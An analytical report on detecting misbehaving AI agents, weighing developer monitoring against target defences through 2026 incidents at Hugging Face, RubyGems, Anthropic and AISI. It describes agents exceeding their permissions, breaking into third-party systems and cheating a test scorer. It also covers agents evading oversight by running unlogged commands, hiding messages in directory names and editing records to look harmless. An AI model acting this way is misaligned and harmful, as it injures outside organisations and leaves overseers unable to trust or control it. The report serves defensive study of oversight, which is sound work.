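# Detecting misbehaving AI agents: monitoring by the developer or defences at the target

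## What detection means and where it can take place

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for the public. Hugging Face caught the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the alarm that led OpenAI to its own agents came on 19 July. The question is whether to rely mainly on the developer running an agent to catch this sort of behaviour, or on the systems the agent acts against.

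### The parties

An agent is an AI model with access to tools (such as a command line, a browser or a login) that takes many steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. A run is one attempt at one task, and a large company may have many thousands of runs going at once. The developer is the organisation that trains the model. In the main cases here, it also runs the agent on its own computers and for its own purposes. But a customer can also rent a model and build an agent on it, in which case the developer sees the text that passes through its servers but little of the customer's network. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose parameters the developer has published, can run an agent with no developer watching.

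The target is the organisation or person whose systems the agent acts against. There are often intermediaries between the developer and the target. These are third parties whose services the agent uses along the way, such as a cloud host or a package registry (a store from which programs fetch software components).

Outside evaluators are harder to classify. An evaluator that runs a developer's model in its own tests sees nearly what the developer sees, but one that arrives after an incident has only the records. METR, a non-profit that measures what advanced models can do, was in the second position in the summer of 2026. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is based on six days at OpenAI's offices and the records of about 1,300 runs, which the investigators had to go through largely with the help of AI agents. Such an investigation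 can explain misbehaviour but comes too late to catch it.

### One action and the places where it leaves a trace

Suppose a developer gives an agent a hard programming exercise. The agent gets stuck, comes across a stranger's login token (which works much like a password) on a public web page, and uses it to open a private file at a company unrelated to the exercise.

The earliest trace is in the model's reasoning. Many models write out a chain of thought, which is text in which they reason before acting or answering, and the developer can have a second model read it for signs of trouble. The purpose of an act may appear there in plain words, sometimes before the model acts. One agent in the July intrusion wrote, "We're attacking third-party HF using leaked token, potentially outside intended scope" (HF is Hugging Face). But a model can also act without writing down why, and people outside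 the developer do not normally see the chain of thought.

The next place to detect misbehaviour is the tool call, the command that the model sends to the software that carries out its actions. The call specifies the action, including any token, address or file involved. The developer can log the call and can also hold it for inspection. OpenAI's coding product has a mode in which another model reviews calls that need elevated permissions before they run. Agents routinely use tokens to open files with permission, so the reviewer has to know whose token it is. The record may also be wrong. METR found that agents in July had worked out how to run a different command from the one on the record, and had done so, on a small scale, in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI's technical report on the incident maintains that none of the manipulation it observed reached the logs that its graders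 and monitors read. These findings can both be true if there is a separate log that the agent cannot access, and this is a good reason for developers to keep one.

The request then has to cross the developer's own infrastructure. Agents under test usually work in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep them away from other systems. The machines on the way out keep records of logins, connections and processes, known as telemetry. A connection from a machine that should have none is a strong signal even to someone who understands nothing about the agent, although network records show only where the traffic went, not what it was for. The alert of 19 July was of this type. It concerned unusual identity-related calls around an internal software store, and OpenAI at first had no indication that it was related to Hugging Face.

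If the agent goes through a rented cloud machine, the cloud host sees a customer's program sending requests to the outside, which is normal. In July the agents took over an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open without a login, and worked from there. Modal confirmed that neither its platform nor the isolation between its customers had been breached, so its best chance of noticing would have been a change in how that customer's program behaved.

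The target company's logs can show a valid token being used from an unfamiliar address to read a file that the token's owner never opens. The target also has the best record of which files, credentials and machines were affected, but it lacks the agent's task, instructions and reasoning. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a system that uses a language model to sort security alerts by how urgently a person must look at them. A combination of several signals revealed the intrusion. The company then had more than 17,000 recorded events to work from but still could not tell which model was behind them.

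The developer therefore has the most evidence of what an agent intended, and the target has the most evidence of harm. A developer also sees its own agents wherever they go, while a target sees every visitor to its own systems, human or machine, whoever sent them.

### Prevention, detection and response

Prevention makes an act impossible or at least harder, as when a sandbox has no way out or a leaked token no longer works. Detection is recognising the act as misbehaviour. Response is acting on that recognition, for example by ending the run, cutting a connection, replacing a credential or telephoning the other company. A monitor that blocks a tool call does all three in one step, which may be why people use the terms interchangeably, but each can fail while the others work.

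On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, a security tool at OpenAI flagged a port sweep (a machine trying many network ports in turn) inside the research environment. Responders correctly traced the activity to a hacking evaluation whose agents were using the internal software store as a message board. The sensor and the tracing had worked, but the on-call staff misjudged how much the activity mattered and advised that the run did not have to stop. Something similar seems to have happened at the target. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), an IT firm's summary of Hugging Face's later account, reports that several security layers produced signals during the attack but that nothing connected them in time. Detection lag, the time between a harmful action and its recognition, therefore has to run until a person or a system understands what an alert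 means, not just until the alert is raised.

### Misbehaviour and misuse

An agent misbehaves when it exceeds its instructions, whereas an agent that attacks because a person told it to is being misused. The two can look identical at the target. In its disclosure of 16 July, Hugging Face referred to an attacker and considered whether that attacker had used a jailbroken hosted model or an open-weight model without safety rules. According to the later timeline, whose summary is reprinted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the agent was trying to cheat on a test by getting at the solutions.

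The distinction between misbehaviour and misuse matters because only misbehaviour surprises the agent's operator. When an agent misbehaves, its operator wants to know, has the fullest records, and can end the run. When the operator is misusing the agent, he already knows, and his monitoring helps the attack. Detection then falls to the target, the intermediaries and, if the attacker rents a hosted model, the developer, who can look for the malicious request. Evidence of how well a company catches criminals among its customers therefore does not directly show how well it catches its own misbehaving agents, or the reverse.

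The July case is borderline because OpenAI had told its agents to hack. The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a piece of vulnerable software and requires it to produce a working attack. A monitor that checked only for hacking would have flagged every run in the batch. A useful monitor had to detect whether an agent was hacking something that nobody had assigned to it, which depends on knowing the assignment. One agent made this distinction in its reasoning: "The system/user asks exploit target, not external HF." It paused, then proceeded after another agent posted a go-ahead.

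### Three meanings of "main line"

People who argue over the main line of detection may mean different things by the phrase. Without a qualifier, it ordinarily means the place that should notice misbehaviour first, with the others as backup. It can also mean the place that should get most of the money, staff and computing power, or the party that is answerable for a miss and must explain it and perhaps pay for repairs.

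In July 2026, Hugging Face noticed the attack by OpenAI's agents before OpenAI did. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, later asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing to help build cyber defences, as ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports. Under that proposal the developer would pay for work on the defenders' side, whereas OpenAI's published plan put much of its own new effort into watching its agents. OpenAI ran the agents and is the obvious candidate to be held responsible, but the law is unsettled. Marcus Hutchins, a security expert interviewed for Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, pointed out that the offence lies in knowingly hacking a website, and OpenAI may not have intended to attack this one.

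Much confusion comes from switching between these meanings. If a target was the first to notice an incident, it doesn't follow that targets should bear the cost. A developer can also be responsible for its agent without being well placed to notice when it misbehaves, so one can hold the developer fully answerable for failing to detect misbehaviour and still not want to depend on its monitoring.

### Rare events and false alarms

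Any monitor, whether run by the developer or the target, sometimes misses real attacks and sometimes flags harmless behaviour. According to lecture slides from the University of Texas, it is easy to avoid one of these errors, by flagging everything or flagging nothing, but hard to avoid both. When real attacks are rare, false alarms are the bigger problem.

In an invented example, a developer has a million agent runs a day, of which 10 are bad. Its monitor catches 90% of the bad runs and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones (its false alarm rate). The monitor therefore raises 9 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones a day, so fewer than one alert in a hundred is real. The table shows what happens as the false alarm rate falls.

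| False alarm rate | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9 | about 1,000 | about 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 9 | about 100 | about 8% |
| 0.001% | 9 | about 10 | about 47% |

Catching more of the bad runs hardly helps. If the monitor in the top row caught all 10, the share of real alerts would go from 0.9% to 1%. The reason is visible in Bayes' theorem, which gives the probability that a run is bad once an alert has gone off:

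P(bad | alert) = P(bad) × P(alert | bad) ÷ [P(bad) × P(alert | bad) + P(harmless) × P(alert | harmless)]

P(bad) is the base rate, here 10 in a million. P(harmless) is almost 1, so the second term in the brackets dominates unless the false alarm rate is tiny.

In his classic 2000 paper, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson imagined a small office network that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each touching ten records. Even with perfect detection, only about two-thirds of alarms are real when the false alarm rate is 1 in 100,000, and only around 2% when it is 1 in 1,000. Axelsson had little data on how often intrusions occurred, so he assumed the inputs. He also had no experiments on security staff, so he relied on studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills. Those studies suggested that most people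 have stopped believing alarms by the time half of them are false.

The base rate can vary greatly depending on which agents are monitored, though. METR writes that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in its July tests and that about 700 joined the attack. Assuming a total of 50,000, the monitor in the top row of the table would have raised 630 true alerts and about 50 false ones. A monitor that overwhelms reviewers with false alerts on ordinary traffic can therefore work very well on a risky batch of tests, provided someone thinks to run it there.

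A second check on the first monitor's alerts also helps. If it keeps 90% of the true alerts and discards 99% of the false ones, the 1,009 alerts shrink to about 8 true and 10 false. This calculation assumes that the second check is not fooled by the same harmless runs as the first, which is doubtful if the two models are similar. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, argues that false alarms deserve the same close analysis as real detections. Such analysis could show whether two monitors make the same mistakes.

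### The timing condition

A correct alert can still be useless for preventing harm. Detection prevents harm only if

detection time + response time < time to harm

where detection time and time to harm both run from the agent's first step out of bounds, and response time runs from the moment of detection. A later detection may still limit the damage or help explain it.

How demanding this is depends on the harm. In July the agents took under 13 hours to get from running code on one Hugging Face machine to administrator-level control across several groups of servers. OpenAI has since set a goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes after a monitor flags something worrying, and expects responders to pause the activity if they cannot establish that it is a false alarm within another 30 minutes. That adds up to about an hour plus the time the monitor takes to flag the activity, which is well under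 13 hours.

On 11 July, a Hugging Face server exposed its first secrets three minutes after a malicious file was uploaded, too quickly for any human responder at the target to prevent it. OpenAI had a longer warning time. By 09:41 the previous morning, about nineteen hours earlier, an agent had found working Hugging Face tokens and shared them with other agents on the message board inside OpenAI's research environment. However, OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors were not running on those tests.

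## The Hugging Face intrusion as each side saw it

OpenAI's agents were leaving messages for one another two months before they broke into Hugging Face. Most of the evidence about that period comes from OpenAI's August 2026 technical report, so the developer's side is largely self-reported. Hugging Face gave its side in a short disclosure on 16 July and a long technical timeline on 27 July. METR then worked with Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, to examine the agents' transcripts. All times are in UTC.

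### May: notes in the software store

The agents worked in sandboxes with little or no internet access, but they could fetch software packages from an internal store (Artifactory, a JFrog product that OpenAI ran on its own machines). On 8 May, an agent in a training run received a spreadsheet task that depended on files it could not download. It tried to reach the internet through the store and failed, but left a file behind. Four days later, another agent needed a protein database it could not access either. It guessed that other agents might have the file and left a note in the store: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" From 13 May, other agents found such notes and added their own. OpenAI had given all of them the same login to the store, so they could exchange messages there without breaking into anything.

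By 26 May, agents had found, partly through information on the board, a flaw in the store that let them reach the internet. Around the same time, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the board and agents going online without permission. OpenAI does not explain what happened to this observation, but writes that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the board or what the messages meant.

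On 13 May one of the agents also used a stranger's token, which it had found in public, to search Hugging Face for the protein file. On 26 May agents found six such tokens, created a repository on the site, and set up a small relay program on Hugging Face's hosting service to pass their requests to the wider web. OpenAI has no evidence that this activity was connected to the July break-in.

The May activity may have been wider than OpenAI described. In September, an independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, found signs that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts and used them, as early as 13 May, to send oddly formatted files to Hugging Face's servers. Other researchers who reviewed his evidence thought it resembled an attempt to map the network but saw no sign that the attempt had led to a breach, according to *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*,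 a Reuters report in The Straits Times. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had disclosed the 13 May event and had privately told Hugging Face about the new findings.

Wiedermann-Moeller argues that catching the agents in May could have prevented the July attack. That depends on what OpenAI would have done next. When it caught agents abusing the store in early July, it repaired the store, but the same problem returned within days. Hugging Face also missed a chance during the probing, because its servers received the files and there is no sign that anyone there noticed them at the time.

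### 27 June to 7 July: two alerts and a restart

On 26 June, agents taking the hacking test gave themselves administrator rights over the store. The port-sweep alert came the next day. Responders traced it to the message board, which an internal team had seen a month earlier, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Nobody seems to have connected the two observations.

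The agents carried on for another week. They ran their own code inside the store and used the board to pass one another commands and credentials. The traffic grew so heavy that the store stopped working late on 4 July. On 5 July there was a monitoring alert. This time the responders found an administrator account that nobody at OpenAI had authorised, and they opened a security incident. They took the store offline, revoked the agents' credentials, reported the flaw to JFrog, and had a rebuilt store running early on 6 July. OpenAI told METR that the rebuild also erased every message on the board.

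Throwing out the intruder, closing the hole and restoring the service would have been a sensible response to an outsider. But these intruders were OpenAI's own agents, and on 7 July the company approved tests that launched tens of thousands more. At 00:06 on 8 July, about three hours after the earliest runs in METR's sample began, agents reached the public internet through the rebuilt store. By 16:01 they were exchanging messages again, this time by writing them into directory names. OpenAI points out that the internal research model behind these agents had gone through training while the old board and route to the internet were open. The model may therefore have kept the habit of using a board after the old one was erased.

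The restart looks like a worse mistake than the misjudged alert of 27 June. In June the on-call staff had seen a port sweep and had a plausible explanation for it. By 5 July, responders had found administrator-level control of a shared service and had enough evidence linking it to the agents to revoke their credentials. OpenAI still launched the next batch without chain-of-thought monitors. The company now concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

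### 8 to 13 July: the intrusion

Many of the tasks in the new tests had no solution. By OpenAI's count, no model had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An agent with an impossible task and a large budget had days to look for another way to pass.

On 9 July agents took over the program that a Modal customer had left open and used it as their base. According to noze, Hugging Face's reconstruction shows them running commands there from 04:01, but OpenAI's puts the first command at 08:30. Lags calculated from these timelines are therefore less exact than they appear.

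The agents shared working Hugging Face tokens on 10 July. At 04:38 on Saturday 11 July, they obtained the first secrets from a Hugging Face server, and at 16:07 an agent ran its first command on one of the company's machines. Hugging Face later counted 7,677 actions for that Saturday, 44% of the roughly 17,600 it recovered from the whole campaign.

The attack then weakened, apparently for reasons unrelated to detection. Around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment, including those coordinating the attack. METR thinks an outside process killed them, because so many stopped at once and none had talked about running out of budget at that point. OpenAI's account mentions no decision to stop them. The remaining agents continued through Sunday, and shortly before 01:00 on Monday they were copying Hugging Face's private source code.

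On Monday 13 July, Hugging Face locked the remaining agents out and asked Modal to cut off their access to its customer's program too. The last recorded action came at 14:14. Some agents mistook the lockout for a technical fault, and one decided to wait for the service to recover.

### What Hugging Face saw

From the target's side, the intrusion consisted mostly of failed attempts. *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026) highlights Hugging Face's main lesson, that a human attacker could have found the same weaknesses, but the agents could try far more paths and replace a failed one much faster. Only 56 of the 17,600 actions, about 0.3%, took data out, according to *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)*, Hatagale's analysis for the security firm SecureLayer7. Defenders had to connect "thousands of low-signal events across several systems" while the agent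 kept trying new paths, Hugging Face wrote in a passage quoted in Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility*.

Some of the target's defences worked without anyone recognising an attack. On 10 July, the day before the break-in, Hugging Face turned away some of the agents as bots because their requests came from an OpenAI server. A site as busy as Hugging Face presumably turns away bots all the time, so this would have looked routine.

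Hugging Face's disclosure gives no time for the first alert or the first human response, and neither do the detailed summaries of its timeline by noze and Hatagale. Hugging Face wrote on Thursday 16 July that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", which points to Monday 13 July, and its staff had cut network access by the time of the agents' last action that day. If Hugging Face did recognise the intrusion on Monday, it did so between 43 and 58 hours after the first secrets leaked.

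An alert probably existed before then. Hatagale reports that Hugging Face's system had combined its signals into a coherent picture of an attack but did not raise the alert's severity or page the on-call team. This account fits Hugging Face's own disclosure better than noze's reading that nothing connected the signals in time. In both summaries, the alert's severity stayed too low. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages someone within minutes, "any day of the week", so escalation very likely failed partly because it was the weekend. It is unclear how many hours were lost.

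OpenAI's alerts also came on weekends, on Saturday 27 June and on Sundays 5 and 19 July. OpenAI's on-call staff investigated each time, so its difficulty on 27 June was with judgement, not staffing.

Much of what Hugging Face learned came from outside its own systems. While removing the agents, its staff retrieved the agents' logs from the program on Modal. The company says, in a passage reprinted by Schneier on Security, that it rebuilt the attack from those logs and matched them against its own. The agents had disguised much of their traffic, and a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Opus and Fable models refused to do much of the analysis because of their safety rules. Hugging Face switched to an open-weight model from the Chinese company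 Z.ai. A target that noticed the attack just as early but lacked the agents' logs or a second model would have understood much less of it.

### How the two investigations met

On 17 July, the day after the disclosure, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected its data. OpenAI knew by then that an autonomous agent had carried out the attack, and less than two weeks earlier it had cleaned up after its own agents. The hacking tests were still running, and OpenAI's report does not mention any check at this stage on whether its agents might be responsible.

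The alert of 19 July concerned a new attack, this time on OpenAI itself. That day, agents running on a different internal model recovered keys and code that the earlier agents had left in the store, and used them to regain administrator rights. OpenAI writes that this activity played no part in the events at Hugging Face. OpenAI therefore found the Hugging Face intrusion by chance, while investigating an alert about something else. Without the new attack, it might have discovered the intrusion later or learned of it from Hugging Face.

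Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert fired at 12:03. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of the monitoring tool that had raised the alert, and took control of the machine running the secrets store.

Investigators found the link to Hugging Face through an outside storage service, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. Agents had been keeping files and tools in an account there, and the files included Hugging Face credentials. On 20 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to have the credentials replaced. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them while responding to its own incident. Willison, who compiled a timeline from OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, calls this his favourite detail of the affair.

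Matching credentials made a connection possible but did not prove it, since two attackers can steal the same password. Hugging Face's investigation had also turned up the same account at Organization 1 and the hostname (network name) of OpenAI's software store. The hostname was much stronger evidence because it points to a particular organisation, which means that the target's records contained a clue to the developer's identity. OpenAI does not specify when Hugging Face found the hostname, or whether anyone there had recognised whose it was before the two companies compared notes.

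OpenAI announced its agents' involvement on 21 July. By then it had disabled 311 repositories agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts they had created. It stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible on 25 July, and on 29 July it shut down another version from the same family that it had overlooked.

### Where Reuters' sources and OpenAI differ

Before OpenAI published its report, Reuters compiled an account from people familiar with the investigation, which The Straits Times ran as *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*. The two accounts differ in several details but agree on the central point that OpenAI did not realise its agents were responsible until after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July.

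Reuters' sources say staff spotted clues in internal logs over the weekend of 18 and 19 July, but Reuters could not establish what had made them look. OpenAI says the alert on the Sunday led to the discovery. Both accounts can be true if the alert sent staff to the logs, but not if someone had started looking on the Saturday. The sources, who include Hugging Face's co-founder Thomas Wolf, also say the companies first communicated about the hack around 20 July, whereas OpenAI reports contact on 17 July. Wolf may not have counted the earlier contact because it was a customer's enquiry.

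Other claims are harder to reconcile. One source told Reuters that monitoring systems had been disconnected in some earlier tests of the models. OpenAI's report describes no such case, though it does acknowledge that the tests ran without the usual safeguards. Sources also mentioned notes in which an agent explained to future versions of itself how to escape OpenAI's controls. These may be the message board, as described by people who had seen only part of it. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the story contained "several inaccuracies" but did not respond when asked to describe them, so it is unclear which claims the company disputes.

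Reuters' sources offer an explanation for the delay, which OpenAI's report does not. Four people familiar with OpenAI's practices said the company ran many tests at once, at high speed, and that these produced so much data that employees sometimes struggled to keep up. That would explain how two groups of staff could each see the message board without either raising a general alarm.

### What METR and Redwood found

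Two METR employees and Redwood's chief scientist agreed with OpenAI on seven questions on 29 July, mostly about what the agents did and why. They took no payment, but OpenAI supplied computing for their analysis that they valued at about $400,000. They worked from a copy of the message board, with about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files, and from transcripts with the agents' reasoning intact. To check that the transcripts were complete enough, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the transcripts covered well over 95% of the activity on the board.

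Roughly 1,200 agents used the board between 8 and 13 July, including the 700 or so that attacked Hugging Face. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 times. On 11 July, once the way into Hugging Face was known, over 90% of the 533 agents then active joined the attack. Their reasoning shows that they knew it was outside their task and unethical, but they joined because they thought it would help the other agents to cheat.

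METR also disagrees with Hugging Face about the motive. Hugging Face inferred from the agents' actions that they had come to steal the test's solutions. METR, which had access to the agents' reasoning, found that they mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer for any task, but they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating. OpenAI was using no such scorer, so the agents could have submitted the answers and received full marks without attacking Hugging Face.

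The most useful finding for detection is that the agents hid little from people. They wrote openly about what they were doing and made no apparent effort to disguise their chain of thought. When they tampered with their records, they were trying to deceive the scorer. The traffic on the board was also a signal, since these agents were supposed to be isolated from one another. A developer that was looking could therefore have detected the misbehaviour easily, but the case provides little evidence of how well monitoring would work against agents that try to avoid it.

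METR acknowledges most of the investigation's limits. The transcripts came from agents that had touched the board, so they cannot show how many of the tens of thousands of other agents misbehaved in other ways. OpenAI had the right to remove non-public information, although METR writes that OpenAI removed nothing important beyond what the text marks. The investigators read the transcripts with help from AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the attacking agents. They caught the model making errors and adopting the point of view of the agents it was studying, and they could not rule out that it had lied to them.

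The agreed scope of METR's work matters most for the choice between monitoring by the developer and defences at the target. It excluded the events of May, the attack of 19 July, and all of OpenAI's detection and response. METR's work therefore supports the account of what the agents did, but not of who at OpenAI saw which alert and when. OpenAI did hire the security firm CrowdStrike, among others, to validate its key findings.

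### The lags

| From | To | Time between |
|---|---|---|
| First note on the message board (12 May, 17:06) | OpenAI's alert (19 July, 12:03) | almost 68 days |
| First internet access after the restart (8 July, 00:06) | OpenAI's alert | about 11½ days |
| First Hugging Face secrets disclosed (11 July, 04:38) | Last agent action, with access already cut (13 July, 14:14) | about 58 hours |
| First Hugging Face secrets disclosed | OpenAI's alert | 8 days 7 hours |
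| Hugging Face's public disclosure (16 July) | OpenAI recognises the link (20 July) | about 4 days |
| OpenAI's alert | OpenAI begins stopping the tests (19 July, 17:37) | 5 hours 34 minutes |

Hugging Face recognised that it was under attack at least 5 days and 21 hours before OpenAI's alert, and about a week before OpenAI understood what had happened. It was still too late to prevent the main harm, because the agents had gained administrator-level control over the weekend and kept their access until Monday. Hugging Face's detection ended the intrusion, although most of the agents were no longer taking part by then, and started the investigation that identified the credentials.

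OpenAI's opportunities all came earlier. Its internal team saw the message board about 46 days before the first secrets leaked, and its on-call staff traced the port sweep to the board two weeks before the leak. The security incident of 5 July gave OpenAI more than five days to act, and the shared tokens gave it 19 hours. OpenAI claims that the monitoring it has since introduced would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach.

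These lead times benefit from hindsight, because nobody has published how many similar alerts at OpenAI came to nothing. A port sweep during a hacking test may well have been an ordinary event. The incident of 5 July is harder to excuse, because responders had already confirmed a takeover of the store and OpenAI had paused some of its tests. Hugging Face had nothing to detect at that point except the probing in May, and OpenAI could have kept the tests switched off.

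## Who noticed first in other incidents

Hugging Face recognised the July attack before OpenAI did, but the order varies in other incidents that have become public since 2025. Some targets noticed the activity themselves, usually without realising that an AI agent was behind it. Others learned of an intrusion only when the developer told them. OpenAI seems to have learned from outside researchers what its agents had done at RubyGems.

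### Noticed but not understood

RubyGems is the standard package registry for the programming language Ruby. Хакер's *Агентов OpenAI связали с атакой на RubyGems* (2026), an article in a Russian magazine, dates the first package linked to the agents to 5 May 2026. More than 2,000 followed on 11 and 12 May. RubyGems' security team saw a sudden surge in traffic, stopped new users from registering for four days and removed over 500 packages, according to Punto Informatico's *Agenti di OpenAI hanno attaccato RubyGems a maggio*. Commercial scanners picked up the flood as well. Mend's *Inside the RubyGems Supply Chain Attack*, a security firm's account of its own product at work, reports that it flagged more than 120 malicious packages on 11 May. (Mend puts the eventual total at tens of thousands, far above the other counts.)

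The defenders therefore reacted quickly, but they thought an ordinary attacker was behind the flood. More than 150 of the packages contained meeting calendars, agendas and other documents copied from the websites of British councils. These documents were already public, so it was unclear why an attacker would go to such trouble to copy them.

On 11 September, three researchers at the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety non-profit, attributed the packages to agents that OpenAI was running internally (Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx, 2026, *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*). They had no access to the agents' reasoning and worked from the public packages and conversations with the affected services. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager* reports that hundreds of packages had "oai" in their name or gave it as their author. Those letters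 prove little on their own, because anyone could have typed them. But 1,397 packages also mentioned a web-reading service that OpenAI's agents had used heavily on a German wiki, and in June the agents at RubyGems sought 49 of the same online files as the agents on the wiki.

OpenAI then confirmed that the agents were its own and said they had been using RubyGems to reach the internet for "benign tasks". Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters, in the report carried by The Straits Times, that OpenAI's employees had not realised this until the Nightingale Collective found it. If so, OpenAI noticed four months after the target did, a much longer delay than in July. OpenAI had set the agents their tasks and presumably had their transcripts throughout.

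RubyGems caught the noisy, fairly harmless part of the attack at once but missed a quieter, more dangerous part. On 12 May the agents tried to exploit a then-unknown flaw that could have exposed other users' API keys, which let a program act on a user's behalf. The flaw came to light only in July, according to TechRadar's *RubyGems say OpenAI agents responsible for undisclosed swarm attack against its infrastructure*, and Kitts and colleagues note that its discovery was unrelated to the agents. RubyGems searched its records and found no sign that anyone had used the flaw successfully, although the researchers could not rule it out.

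RubyGems could delete packages and close accounts, but only OpenAI could stop the runs, and in May nobody at RubyGems had any reason to contact OpenAI because they did not know the agents were OpenAI's. After RubyGems reopened registration, the agents published another 88 packages, the last on 18 June.

The councils were even less able to identify the visitor. The agents had got their code to run on RubyDoc.info, a service that builds documentation for Ruby packages, and they used its servers to fetch the documents. A council's logs would have shown requests from RubyDoc.info for public pages.

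### Found only when somebody looked

The German site, DSEWiki, was a little-known, dormant wiki for software developers. OpenAI's agents used it as a message board and left about 18,000 posts, including answers to their tasks and ways around their restrictions. The posts were far more conspicuous than a stolen key, but a dormant site may have nobody to notice them. It was again the Nightingale Collective that revealed the activity, in early September. A policy of relying on targets to detect misbehaviour has to account for the many systems that nobody watches.

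An OpenAI agent was active on the Australian government's portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, on 18 June 2026. The government heard about this 84 days later, on 10 September. It is unclear when OpenAI noticed the activity, so the delay could reflect slow detection, slow reporting or both. The distinction matters because better monitoring would speed up detection but not reporting.

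Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives a much fuller account of the company's own case. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI announced that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic began to search the records of hacking tests of its Claude models. It reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. By the next day, staff had found six runs in which Claude broke into the real systems of three organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April, so at least one had gone unnoticed for 85 days or more.

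Claude had been told it was in a simulation with no internet access. This was wrong because Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that supplied the test environment, had misunderstood each other. In the most serious incident, a fictional company in the exercise shared its name with a real website. Claude attacked the real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.

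Anthropic wrote to Irregular and all three organisations on 27 July and told the public on 30 July. The two organisations it reached had not detected anything. They were probably not well defended, since Claude got in with basic techniques such as guessing weak passwords. But many other organisations are also poorly defended, and an agent that tries thousands of addresses will tend to find them. In another incident, Claude scanned about 9,000 targets before it broke into one.

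In a third incident, an intermediary reacted long before Anthropic did. Claude published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and PyPI's automatic security systems removed it after roughly an hour. By then 15 real systems had downloaded and run it. One belonged to a security company that installs new packages to check them for malware. Claude stole credentials from that company and used them to get further into its systems. PyPI's defence did not depend on information about Claude or its task, and it probably protected many other users. But the removal came too late for those 15 systems and did not alert Anthropic that a test had gone wrong.

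Anthropic's records contained clear evidence all along. In all four runs against the company with the shared name, the model eventually recognised in its reasoning that the system was real. In the PyPI run, the model wrote early on that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then reasoned its way to the conclusion that the internet was simulated. Anthropic accepts that monitoring the logs in real time would have helped to reveal the problem sooner. It also claims that the safeguards on its public models, which it had left off for these tests, would have blocked the behaviour. That is plausible, but it is the company's own judgement about a hypothetical case.

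Six bad runs in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500. A monitor that caught all six and had a false alarm rate of 0.1% would also have flagged around 141 harmless runs, so about 4% of its alerts would have been real. A few people could read those 147 transcripts in a few days. Reviewing old records is therefore a good way to find out what happened, even with a mediocre monitor, but it comes too late to help the victims.

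Irregular's tests also produced cases involving Meta and Google. In a statement in Piracy Monitor's *AI agents caught engaging in impersonation, social engineering, embedding malicious code*, Irregular says "recent discoveries" have led the industry to investigate more deeply, and it promises a white paper. The statement suggests that reviews of old records found more than Anthropic's incidents, but it does not show who noticed the Meta and Google cases first.

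### Caught while it was happening

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a much shorter delay. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations between 25 and 28 July. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access.

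On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. The team running the exercise started reading the agent's activity within minutes and found that it had proposed a malicious change to a public open-source project. AISI ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. The alert came from general network monitoring and depended on the agent sending data by an unusual route. AISI admits that monitoring built for the exercise could have caught the behaviour sooner.

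A volunteer or employee at the targeted project had meanwhile detected the misbehaviour independently. The agent needed one of the project's maintainers, who decide which changes go in, to accept its code, and it invented several identities to press for approval. A maintainer refused. When somebody publicly challenged the proposed change, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The agent must still have been running then, so the challenge came before AISI shut the runs down and very probably before the alert.

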